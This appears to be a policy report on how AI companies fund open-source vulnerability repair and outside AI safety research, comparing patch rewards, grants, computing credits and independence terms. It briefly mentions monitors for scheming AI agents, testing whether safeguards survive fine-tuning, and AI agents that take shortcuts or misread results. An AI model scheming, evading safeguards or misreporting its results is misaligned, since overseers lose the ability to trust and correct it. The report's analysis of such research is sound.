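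An engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on each selected project. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers reproduce every security finding, remove duplicates and reassess severity before anything reaches a maintainer. They also write patches and tests, but the maintainers decide what to accept. In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 public changes to 19 projects, which had accepted 37 by the time Trail of Bits published its results. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of receiving private reports.

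By early November 2026, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472, or 23% of the issues reported. These are the firm's own figures, and some of the issues may be ordinary bugs. Even so, the scheme was designed to supply patches, and two-thirds of the issues had none.

### Grants and patch rewards

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for the security of free software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The foundation is a non-profit that hosts many free software projects. Two of its security initiatives manage the money: Alpha-Omega, which makes grants to projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body.

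The money is meant to help maintainers sort reports and repair the real flaws. AWS, which gave $2.5 million, lists tools, automation, training and other resources as uses for it. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's aim as going beyond finding flaws to deploying fixes. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, warned in the foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. He put more weight on OpenSSF's ability to help maintainers process reports.

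The announcements set no target for repairs, so the grant will be hard to judge. The results AWS cites date from 2025, before the new funding. Alpha-Omega's grants that year helped Node.js fix two serious flaws. They also helped the operating system FreeBSD move to a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that will be supported until 2030. A bounty would probably not have paid for the FreeBSD work, which was worth doing even without a reported flaw.

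Alpha-Omega had previously made more than 70 grants totaling over $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000 each. At that average, $12.5 million would pay for about 43 more. Such grants can transform a few important projects, but most maintainers will benefit only through shared tools.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller sums to more projects. It launched in November 2024 with $1.25 million, enough to give 125 projects $10,000 each, and combined the money with a three-week security programme. In *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025), GitHub reported that the first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 flaws identified by its own code scanner. Scanner alerts vary greatly in importance, and without a comparison group it is unclear how many of these flaws the projects would have fixed anyway.

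Google has paid for repairs more directly through its Patch Rewards Program. When the program began in 2013, it offered $500 to $3,133.70 for security improvements to important free software, once the maintainers had accepted them. In 2020 Google added advance payments of $5,000 or $30,000 for projects that needed money before they could do the work.

Google's ordinary bounties have also begun to favour repair. In 2026 Google reduced its standard rewards for flaws in Chrome and began to give additional consideration to reports that suggest a fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. But it hasn't published a price for fixes, so researchers can't tell whether writing one is worth the effort.

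### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing put far more into tools than into maintainers' time. When the project launched in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, another host of free software projects.

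The $2.5 million is probably Anthropic's share of the March grant, since five corporate groups giving that amount each would total $12.5 million. If so, adding the two announcements would count the $2.5 million twice. The 25-to-1 ratio overstates the imbalance a little, because Anthropic values the credits at its own prices and recipients can use them to write patches as well as to find flaws.

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. In October, Anthropic said it would move existing members to a broader access programme for security professionals. The partners mostly work on their own systems. Separately, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 free software projects and published its progress on a dashboard. The table compares the first figures with the latest. Coopersmith (2026) reproduces some of the first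 figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Measure | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of all candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

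By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate overstates how many were new flaws likely to be fixed, because it includes duplicates of known flaws and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

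In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the early results. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy allows before it publishes a flaw. Some patches appear without a public notice, so the company probably missed them. It also admitted that its reports were adding work for already overworked maintainers.

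The first reason is now much weaker. By 2 November, maintainers had had at least 164 days to deal with the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no recorded patch. Some may have turned out to be duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, but the overload now looks like the main explanation.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to settle. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that outsiders can later check against the full report. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding afterwards, but it does not show that the flaw is serious.

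VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 629 on the dashboard, and calls the project's record a staggering failure. But VulnCheck's count of 442 catalogued flaws suggests that the ledger is incomplete, so 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck also sells information about security flaws, so it has an interest in the argument. Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many of each month's reports maintainers have fixed, rejected or not yet answered.

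### Putting a dollar value on a patch

A company that wants to pay for patches needs a way to set the price, and *BountyBench* (2025), by Andy Zhang and colleagues, offers one. The researchers took 40 real bounties, worth between $10 and $30,485, from 25 software systems and gave AI agents three tasks for each flaw. In the detection task, an agent had to find the flaw and demonstrate an attack without being told what to look for. In the exploitation task, it received a description of the flaw and had to make the attack work. In the patching task, it had to change the code so that a known attack failed and the program still worked.

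The researchers could then add up the bounties for the tasks each agent completed. OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, detected 12.5% of the flaws, worth $3,720, and patched 90%, worth $14,152. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the most flaws, 67.5%. A company could value an exploit at the bounty for the flaw it demonstrates, though a criminal might make much more from the exploit.

These models date from the first half of 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then, especially at finding flaws. The results also make repair look easier than it is, because a patch passed once it blocked a known attack and the program's tests still ran. A maintainer also has to consider other attacks, older versions and whether the code will be easy to maintain. The backlog at Patch the Planet suggests that these extra checks take a lot of work.

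Bounties are also a poor guide to how much to pay for a patch, because they mostly reflect the harm a flaw could do rather than the hours needed to repair it. A company could use bounties to decide which repairs come first, then pay for each one according to the labour it needs.

### Patches, time or tools

This example uses invented figures to compare three ways a company can pay for repairs. The volunteers described earlier have 40 hours a month, or 480 hours a year. Each flaw takes eight hours, with five spent on checking it and writing the patch and three on review and release. With $100,000, the company can pay outsiders $625 for each accepted patch, buy 1,000 hours of a maintainer's time at $100 an hour, or supply a tool that halves the time spent on checking and patching.

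| Support | Maintainers' hours per year | Hours per repair | Repairs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 8 | 60 |
| Paid patches, all usable | 480 | 3 | 160 |
| Paid patches, half of them unusable | 480 | 6 | 80 |
| Paid maintainer time | 1,480 | 8 | 185 |
| Tool | 480 | 5.5 | 87 |
| Paid time and tool together | 1,480 | 5.5 | 269 |

Paying for patches works well only if most of them are good, because maintainers spend three hours on each patch, even the bad ones. The value of paid time depends less on the quality of what outsiders send. Combining tools and labour, as in the last row, costs more than the other options unless the tool is free, but the two work better together because a tool saves time on every hour of labour that the company adds.

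Paying for patches is the easiest design for outsiders to exploit. They can split one repair into several patches, present code cleanup as a security improvement, or block the demonstrated attack but leave a close variant working. In the worst case, someone adds a flaw under one name and collects a reward for repairing it under another. Automatic tests can catch some bad patches, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, but a live project has no organiser who knows where all the flaws are.

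The company can limit these tricks by paying once per underlying flaw and refusing to pay people to repair code they recently wrote. It could hold back a quarter of the reward for 90 days in case someone finds a way around the patch. It should also pay maintainers for every patch they review, because paying only for accepted patches would give them a reason to accept bad ones.

Paying for a maintainer's time creates less obvious problems. The maintainer might spend security money on new features, or an employer might stop paying for work that a grant now covers. A sponsor can also abuse the arrangement by pressing the maintainer to prioritize repairs to software that the sponsor's own products use. A target for the number of reports closed would give maintainers a reason to reject reports of real flaws, because rejecting a report is the quickest way to close it.

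Regularly published data on how long serious flaws have gone unfixed would be more informative than a timesheet. The company could also give the money through a body such as Alpha-Omega, which would make it harder for any one donor to set a project's priorities. The company should commit funding for at least a year or two, since a maintainer can't give up other paid work for a grant that may end in three months.

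**Supplying tools** gives the sponsor the most room to overstate its contribution. It can value free credits at full price and advertise the number of flaws its tool has found, while the maintainers do the remaining work. It can also exaggerate how serious the flaws are, perhaps unintentionally. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

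Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends findings to maintainers without human review, because that review had become the bottleneck. The tool can therefore shift work to maintainers as well as save it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were duplicates and one was wrong. curl's much poorer results, described earlier, suggest that individual projects can differ greatly from this average.

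The scanner has sensible safeguards. Maintainers have to opt in and can pause the reports, and Anthropic says the service is for teams with time to investigate more findings. That leaves out the projects with the longest queues, which need labour more urgently than another scanner.

Some of the most useful preparation for scans is cheap. Trail of Bits found that AI tools produced far fewer false alarms when a project had written down which attacks it tries to prevent and how it rates severity. A company could pay a maintainer for a few days to write this document before it offers the project any scans. The document would also help with reports from other companies' tools.

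## Grants, fellowships and computing credits for outside researchers

A company that funds research into questions such as why AI models deceive their users has to pay before it knows what it will get, because the researchers usually can't predict what they will produce. This differs from funding a software maintainer, who can say roughly what another hundred paid hours will produce. The company also has to choose a topic, decide whether to offer cash or computing credits, find people to select the winners, and agree on the length of the grant, access to models and the right to publish. These choices affect what the researchers find out and whether anyone believes them.

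### Seven company schemes

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. The fund is now managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are the four companies, according to the Forum's publication *AI Safety Fund*.

Later that year, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. OpenAI made the offer with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and didn't say how they would split the cost. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half came from Schmidt's philanthropy, but cited no evidence.

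The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads a coalition called the Alignment Project. Its supporters include AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as public bodies and charities, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI also runs its own Safety Fellowship (OpenAI, 2026).

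Three more schemes appeared in 2026. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund for studying how AI agents interact. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers free use of Tinker, the company's service for customising AI models. On 14 October, the chipmaker Nvidia made the largest pledge, promising British researchers computing it valued at $250 million.

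| Scheme and funders | Sum | Form | Who selects | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | Over $10 million | Grants | An independent institute at first; the companies' industry body took over management in 2025 | Two rounds of grants; apparently no public evaluation |
| Superalignment Fast Grants: OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Grants of $100,000 to $2 million; student fellowships of $150,000 | OpenAI | Apparently no public evaluation |
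| Alignment Project: companies, public bodies and charities | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Cash, computing credits and expert support | UK AISI, with outside reviewers | 60 projects chosen in February 2026 |
| Safety Fellowship: OpenAI | Total not announced | Stipend, computing and mentoring | OpenAI | Papers, benchmarks or datasets due by February 2027 |
| Multi-agent fund: Google DeepMind and four partners | Up to $10 million | Grants of up to $1 million | The funders; Schmidt Sciences runs the process | Awards due in autumn 2026 |
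| Tinker grants: Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits | Thinking Machines Lab | Too early |
| British research pledge: Nvidia | $250 million over five years | Computing | Not announced | Too early |

Adding up the sums would be misleading, because some are cash and others are computing credits valued by the donor. The pooled funds also include money from governments and philanthropists. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't break down the $10 million by partner. A company that wants recognition for its contribution should publish its own share, listing cash and computing credits separately.

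### Choosing a topic

The multi-agent fund responds to a gap that Delaney and colleagues found in 2024. Its call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, focuses on agents with different owners that interact on shared systems, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. The funders want realistic simulated markets for testing agents, ways to predict how large groups of agents will behave, secure methods for agents to prove their identity, and tools for controlling them.

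Reviewers also judge "philanthropic fit", the call's term for whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Every company should ask applicants about this, but applicants have an obvious reason to say that nobody else would pay, so reviewers should look for potential customers themselves. For example, a tool that stops a shopping agent from overpaying has plenty of potential buyers, but a method for detecting collusion among thousands of agents with different owners has no obvious buyer, because each owner would prefer that somebody else paid.

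The Alignment Project had a much broader call, and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one of the winning teams includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Their work includes studying how to design an AI system's memory, since developers can make a system forget in ways that a human employee can't. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. A company could hardly have written a narrow call for either project, because it would have had to think of the idea first.

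The Alignment Project describes safety as a problem in economics, cognitive science or complexity theory, so researchers can use the methods they already know. This avoids much of the switching cost that Myers found in biomedicine.

A narrow call for proposals suits a company that knows which tool it needs. Reviewers can compare the proposals fairly easily because they address similar problems. The AI Safety Fund, for example, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. One of the resulting grants went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

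Some research topics are close to ordinary product development. Nvidia says its computing will be dedicated to the safety and security of AI agents. But one of the groups it names, an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, develops ways for AI systems to learn and adapt, and another, SOFAIR at University College London, explores new AI architectures. Both groups could use the computing for valuable safety research, but they could also use it to make AI more capable. To guard against safetywashing, a donor can ask each team to name the danger its project should reduce and the result that would show the project had failed.

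### Cash or credits

A donor of computing credits can announce a larger sum than it spends, because donors usually value credits at list price, which includes their profit, and researchers may leave some unused.

Suppose a company gives a researcher $50,000 in credits and spends 40 cents to supply each dollar's worth (all figures here are invented). She uses $40,000 of them, which costs the company $16,000. Without the grant, she would have bought $10,000 of computing from the company, so it also loses $6,000 of profit on that sale. The grant therefore costs the company $22,000, or 44% of its face value.

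This saving depends on spare capacity. If paying customers are waiting for every chip, each hour given away costs the company what a customer would have paid, and the same grant costs $40,000. During a chip shortage, credits may therefore cost the company more than their critics assume. The company is also more likely to withdraw them then, because it will want the chips back.

Nvidia's arrangement is less direct, because it will pay for access through British cloud companies in its partner programme. When it announced the arrangement, it had not yet agreed on suppliers or commercial terms. Some of the money could return to Nvidia if those companies buy more of its chips to meet the demand. The research will also include work with Nvidia's security software, OpenShell, which may improve the software and make it better known.

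Even at face value, the pledge is small for Nvidia. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, which is about $44 million an hour. The $50 million of computing Nvidia promises each year, which CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* also reports, equals about 68 minutes of revenue.

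OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million in cash. The company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). That is about $2.3 million an hour, so the grant equals a little over three hours of revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and these comparisons don't show how much either company ought to give, but they suggest that both could give several times as much with little effect on their finances.

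Researchers may still need computing credits badly. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pays fellows on its Astra programme $8,400 a month and budgets about $15,000 a month for computing for each fellow who runs experiments, so computing takes about 64% of the combined sum. OpenAI's 2023 student fellowship was split evenly, with $75,000 for living costs and $75,000 for computing and other research expenses.

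Researchers can't use credits to pay rent, recruit volunteers for a study or buy access to a rival company's model. The limit on access matters for safety testing because a researcher who wants to compare five companies' models but has free use of only one will probably study that one. Cash for computing avoids this problem. OpenAI told applicants for the student fellowship that it hoped to pay the computing money directly to students instead of their universities, so that the students could decide how to use it.

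The Alignment Project decides case by case what support to give. Its packages can combine cash for salaries with computing credits, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, and AWS provides the computing, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. A company with less administrative help could offer each winner a choice between, say, $50,000 in credits and $25,000 in cash, and would learn that credits are not what winners lack if most chose the cash.

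### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents that can write code and run experiments replace some of a researcher's hours with computing, so computing becomes a larger part of the cost of research. A grant that assumes researchers do this work themselves may give them too little computing.

Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year and can run 50 experiments in that time, each using $1,000 of computing, for a total of $200,000. Now suppose AI agents let her supervise 300 experiments a year, but each costs $1,500 because the agents use computing too. If a $200,000 grant still sets aside $150,000 for her pay, the remaining $50,000 covers only 33 experiments and runs out with most of the year left. If the company instead pays for four months of her time and spends $150,000 on computing, she can run 100. Employing her for the full year at this pace would cost $600,000, a quarter of it for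 her pay.

These invented figures are numbers of experiments, and an experiment is of little use until somebody has checked it. If agents often misread their results or take shortcuts, checking could use up all the hours the agents save, just as AI-generated reports of software flaws have overwhelmed maintainers. The gain should be largest where a computer can score the outcome, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks. It should be much smaller for a project like Bergemann and Morris's, where the hard part is deciding what to model.

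A company can't predict how quickly the balance between pay and computing will change over a two-year grant. It could let researchers move money between the two without asking permission, and offer more credits halfway through to those who have run out. It should also let them spend the money on other companies' models. A researcher whose agents run on the donor's model relies on the donor for both her funding and the model she needs to do the study, and the donor may be able to read her plans in its usage records.

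### Who selects the winners

OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project separates the donor from the choice of projects more clearly than the other schemes. UK AISI had already assessed the applications, so the money paid for more projects from an existing list. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, they received an average of £450,000 each, and OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 of them.

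UK AISI first assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose the winners, who made up 7.5% of the original applicants, or nearly 60% of those who wrote a full proposal.

A two-stage application saves applicants a lot of wasted work. For example, if 800 people each spend ten hours on a first application and 100 of them are invited to spend another 60 on a full proposal, the total is 14,000 hours (these figures are invented). Requiring a full proposal from everyone would take 56,000 hours, most of them spent by people who receive nothing.

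An outside selector can still have ties to the donors. UK AISI tells potential recruits that it has priority access to leading AI models. It presumably gets this access from the companies that build them, some of which now support its grants. UK AISI also lists a Google DeepMind researcher among the expert advisers who guide the project's research focus. These ties don't show that anyone has favoured a company, but a selector should publish such ties and keep people with a stake in a proposal out of the decision.

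An independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund at first and invited selected researchers to take part in the initial round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it would close, and the companies' own industry body took over the fund. The fund later announced 11 new grantees from more than 100 proposals. It described the review as rigorous but did not name the reviewers or say whether they had finished before the handover. A grant agreement should name a substitute in case the independent administrator closes.

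The funders of the multi-agent fund consider applications jointly, but whichever of them pays for a project may add its own limits or guidance in the final award documents. Two winners could therefore work under different rules. Applicants should ask to see the rules before they accept, and the funders could help by publishing one set of minimum terms.

### Size and length

In December 2025, the AI Safety Fund announced 11 grantees, who received more than $5 million in total, or over $450,000 each on average. The multi-agent fund offers up to $300,000 for pilot studies and $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years. Its $10 million could support ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000. Smaller grants make sense while nobody knows which approach will work, and keeping some money in reserve would let the funders extend the best projects.

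Overheads can take a large share of a grant. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that runs the application process, limits them to 10% of any award it funds, so at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant goes to research. If a university instead added overheads equal to half the direct costs, only $667,000 would be left. But some universities may refuse a grant with such a strict limit, or expect the researcher to find the difference elsewhere. The Alignment Project instead pays all of a project's eligible costs, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

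Schmidt Sciences normally funds longer projects through a series of one-year gifts, and later years depend on progress towards the goals in the proposal. This limits the loss if a team drifts to other work, but it also discourages the risky changes of direction that long, failure-tolerant grants allow, and makes it harder for a laboratory to hire anyone for two years. Schmidt Sciences will pay for several years in advance when a university legally needs this to employ a researcher. Guaranteeing the salaries in every grant and reviewing only the other spending would be simpler.

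OpenAI's fellowship lasts just under five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Each fellow should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. That is feasible for people who arrive with a clear question and a working method, but it leaves little time to learn a new field or recover from a failed experiment. Thinking Machines Lab supports projects for up to six months, with scheduled check-ins (*Safety Research Grants*). Schemes this short can test whether a researcher is worth supporting for longer, if a longer grant is available afterwards.

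Fast funding matters too, because AI companies replace their models so often. OpenAI promised applicants for its 2023 grants an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The AI Safety Fund called for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners about a year later, although they may have received their money earlier.

The multi-agent fund accepts proposals from individual researchers, but a winner without an employer faces a further delay, because they have to find a non-profit to manage the money before the award becomes final. A company could arrange for a non-profit to do this in advance and pay its fee.

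### Access to models

A researcher who can only send questions to a model can measure how often it gives dangerous answers. If she can also fine-tune it, or train it further on new examples, she can test whether its safeguards survive. To study how it works internally, she needs its weights, the numbers set during training. To learn what a particular stage of training did to it, she needs earlier versions, which companies rarely share.

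The AI Safety Fund said at its launch that it would support only research on models already in use. That rule keeps grantees away from confidential products, but it also means they can't warn anyone before a release. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its public service and have no access to internal systems.

OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing. It argues that independent teams are better suited to exploring theory and unusual ideas, which would be especially valuable if today's methods stop working. This is reasonable for economists and mathematicians, who may not need a model at all. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves the company in control of the experiments most likely to embarrass it. A company that funds tests of its products should also provide the access those tests require,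 since money can't replace it.

Thinking Machines publishes the weights of its Inkling models, and its credits pay for fine-tuning, so its grantees can run experiments that OpenAI's fellows may not be able to. One suggested project would train a model in defensive skills, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and then measure how much the training also helps an attacker. The researchers would have to check whether any advantage for defenders is real, because the model may still have offensive skills that only appear after further training.

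Another project would remove dangerous material from a model's training data and test what harmful skills it can still learn from the rest. Thinking Machines also welcomes evidence that some lasting safeguards are impossible, a topic a company might have been tempted to omit. The results may not apply to the largest closed models, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiments.

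### From award to published work

Most of the schemes in the table are too new to judge, but the AI Safety Fund has been making grants since 2024. At the start it promised to publish the research outcomes on its website. Its later announcement lists 11 grantees and their project titles, but no findings. The Frontier Model Forum lists four news items about the fund between April 2024 and December 2025, all about grant-making. Individual grantees may have published good papers, but the fund does not seem to have collected them or assessed what they achieved.

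The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its first grants seven months later. It published a full list of the winners, so outsiders can look for their papers as they appear. Nine months after the awards, it is still early for results, particularly in mathematics and economics, where a paper can take years.

In February 2026 UK AISI and the government said that the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer. The project's website later said that it was closed to applications and was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although UK AISI expects other academic grants, according to *The Alignment Project*. Researchers who had prepared for the summer round lost the time they spent on it. A sponsor should announce a second round only once it has the money and staff to run it.

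OpenAI told students that it hoped to continue the one-year fellowship in its Fast Grants program if it went well. In May 2024, about five months after launching the grants, the company disbanded the Superalignment team behind them. The people best placed to assess the grantees' work and recommend renewal had moved on, however good that work was.

Tracking the results would cost little. The company could give each grant a number for researchers to cite in their papers, and keep a public page that links every award to its publications, data and code. It could hold back the last 5% of the money until it receives a short report, and accept reports on failed projects on the same terms as reports on successful ones. The page would show what grantees did with the money, but the company would need a comparison group to learn what they would have done without it.

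### Does the funder shape the findings?

Medicine provides the largest body of evidence, because companies have sponsored many trials of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

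Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may sponsor more promising products, so the ratios don't measure the effect of money alone. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and the papers that are published may still be sound. An AI company could get similarly favorable findings by paying for tests against attacks that its safeguards already stop.

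The comparison is closest when a company funds research on its own model. It is much weaker when the company funds work on, say, the mathematics of agreements between agents, because no particular answer would help the company sell anything.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research. They looked up the funding of computer science academics at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose sources they could identify had received money from these companies. They argue that this funding improves a company's public image, influences which questions researchers ask and helps the company find sympathetic academics.

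The figures show how common the ties are, but not that the money changed anyone's conclusions. The comparison with tobacco companies is extreme, because those companies deliberately campaigned to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The argument that funding influences which questions researchers study is more convincing than any claim that it leads them to falsify their answers. If most grants pay for work on jailbreaks, researchers will study jailbreaks, and perhaps nobody will examine whether a company should have released its model.

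Meta gave outside academics unusually strong protections when it worked with them to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the 2020 US election. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over what their papers reported. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer and published his assessment in *Independence by permission* (2023).

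Wagner judged the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for others. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far better than the academics what it contained. The academics could write freely about the analyses they received, but they might never learn which others they should have requested. Researchers who study an AI model through tests that its developer runs for them would face the same difficulty.

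### Terms that protect independence

A company that funds outside research may be tempted to pick friendly researchers. To address this, it can pay an independent body in advance to select the proposals and give up any vote on them. However, the company has usually influenced the topic by then, and applicants may avoid questions they think it would dislike. Letting the independent body write part of the call for proposals, and reserving perhaps a fifth of the money for subjects outside the call, would reduce the company's influence over the topic but would not remove applicants' caution.

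Pooling money makes researchers less dependent on any one company. If one of four equal donors withdraws over a finding, three-quarters of the budget remains. But AI companies share some interests, since a danger common to all their models could lead to regulation of them all. Research on such dangers is safer in a pool that includes governments and philanthropists, although governments have interests of their own. One donor can also matter a lot within a pool. OpenAI, for example, provided 21% of the Alignment Project's total funding.

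Researchers should have the right to publish without the company's approval. The grant agreement could give the company 30 days to comment on a paper and let it ask for a delay of up to 90 days if publication would reveal an unfixed security flaw. The agreement should set a final date after which the researcher decides whether to publish, because otherwise the company could delay a paper indefinitely by not fixing the flaw. If a model produces instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon, an outside expert could decide what to leave out of the paper, but the researcher should still be free to report that the model produced them.

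Schmidt Sciences lets researchers and their institutions own the results unless the award agreement says otherwise, so they can share a new defence with other companies. But neither ownership nor a right to publish helps researchers who never received the data, as happened with Meta, or who keep quiet because they hope for another grant. Researchers would have less reason to keep quiet if somebody outside the company decided on renewals, especially in schemes that pay one year at a time.

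People who test safeguards also need legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid the attacks that a grant pays for, and an automatic system may close the researcher's account for trying them. The company can promise in writing not to sue over good-faith testing within agreed limits, and name someone who can restore an account within a day or two. It should extend the promise to researchers it does not fund, or only those it has chosen will be able to test its products without risking a lawsuit from the company. The promise can't bind prosecutors, other companies or members of the public whose data a test exposes, so the agreement still has to prohibit tests that affect real users or other people's systems.

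These protections don't oblige the company to act on what it learns. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* points out that OpenAI gave no details of how its fellows' findings would affect product decisions. A grant agreement could require the company to reply publicly to each finished study of its models within 60 days, stating what it will change or why it will change nothing. The company could still reject a sound finding, but the researcher would see its reasons and could answer them.

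## Public recognition and research careers

A researcher on a two-year grant also needs a record that will persuade someone to hire or fund her when the grant ends. A company can add to that record cheaply by naming her in a public notice, giving her an award or writing a paper with her. It is less clear whether such recognition produces more defensive work.

Recognition could increase defensive and safety research in three ways. It could encourage recipients to continue their work. Testing this requires comparing them with equally good people who did not receive an award. Recognition could also help employers, funders and customers identify good researchers, which would make defensive work a better career. Testing this requires data on job offers or sales. Finally, it could draw other researchers to the recipient's subject. Testing this requires comparing subjects that won awards with similar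 ones that did not.

In all three cases, judges give awards to people and subjects they expect to do well, so later success may reflect the judges' accurate predictions rather than any effect of the award.

### Effects on the recipient

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, avoided this problem by drawing the winners at random. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she screened new contributors to the German-language Wikipedia to remove vandals and advertisers. About 370 remained, and 150 of them received an award called the Edelweiss with Star. Winners got a picture and a message on their page, and a place on a public list. The award came with no money, and it couldn't help anyone's career because winners appeared only under their pseudonyms.

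In the month after the award, 42% of the 1,617 newcomers who won it were active, compared with 35% of the 2,390 who did not. Counting only people who edited articles, the figures were 36% and 32%. Winners were also more likely to join discussions with other editors (19% against 13%), which is dull but necessary work, like software maintenance. The gap in activity then shrank to 26% against 23% in the fourth quarter after the award, and by the fifth quarter the difference could have been chance. Some winners had received a second or third award by then, so the later figures don't isolate the first award's effect.

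This is good evidence that recognition can keep volunteers going, but it doesn't show that they did better work. A new defence may also take a year to develop, much longer than the evening it takes to correct an encyclopedia.

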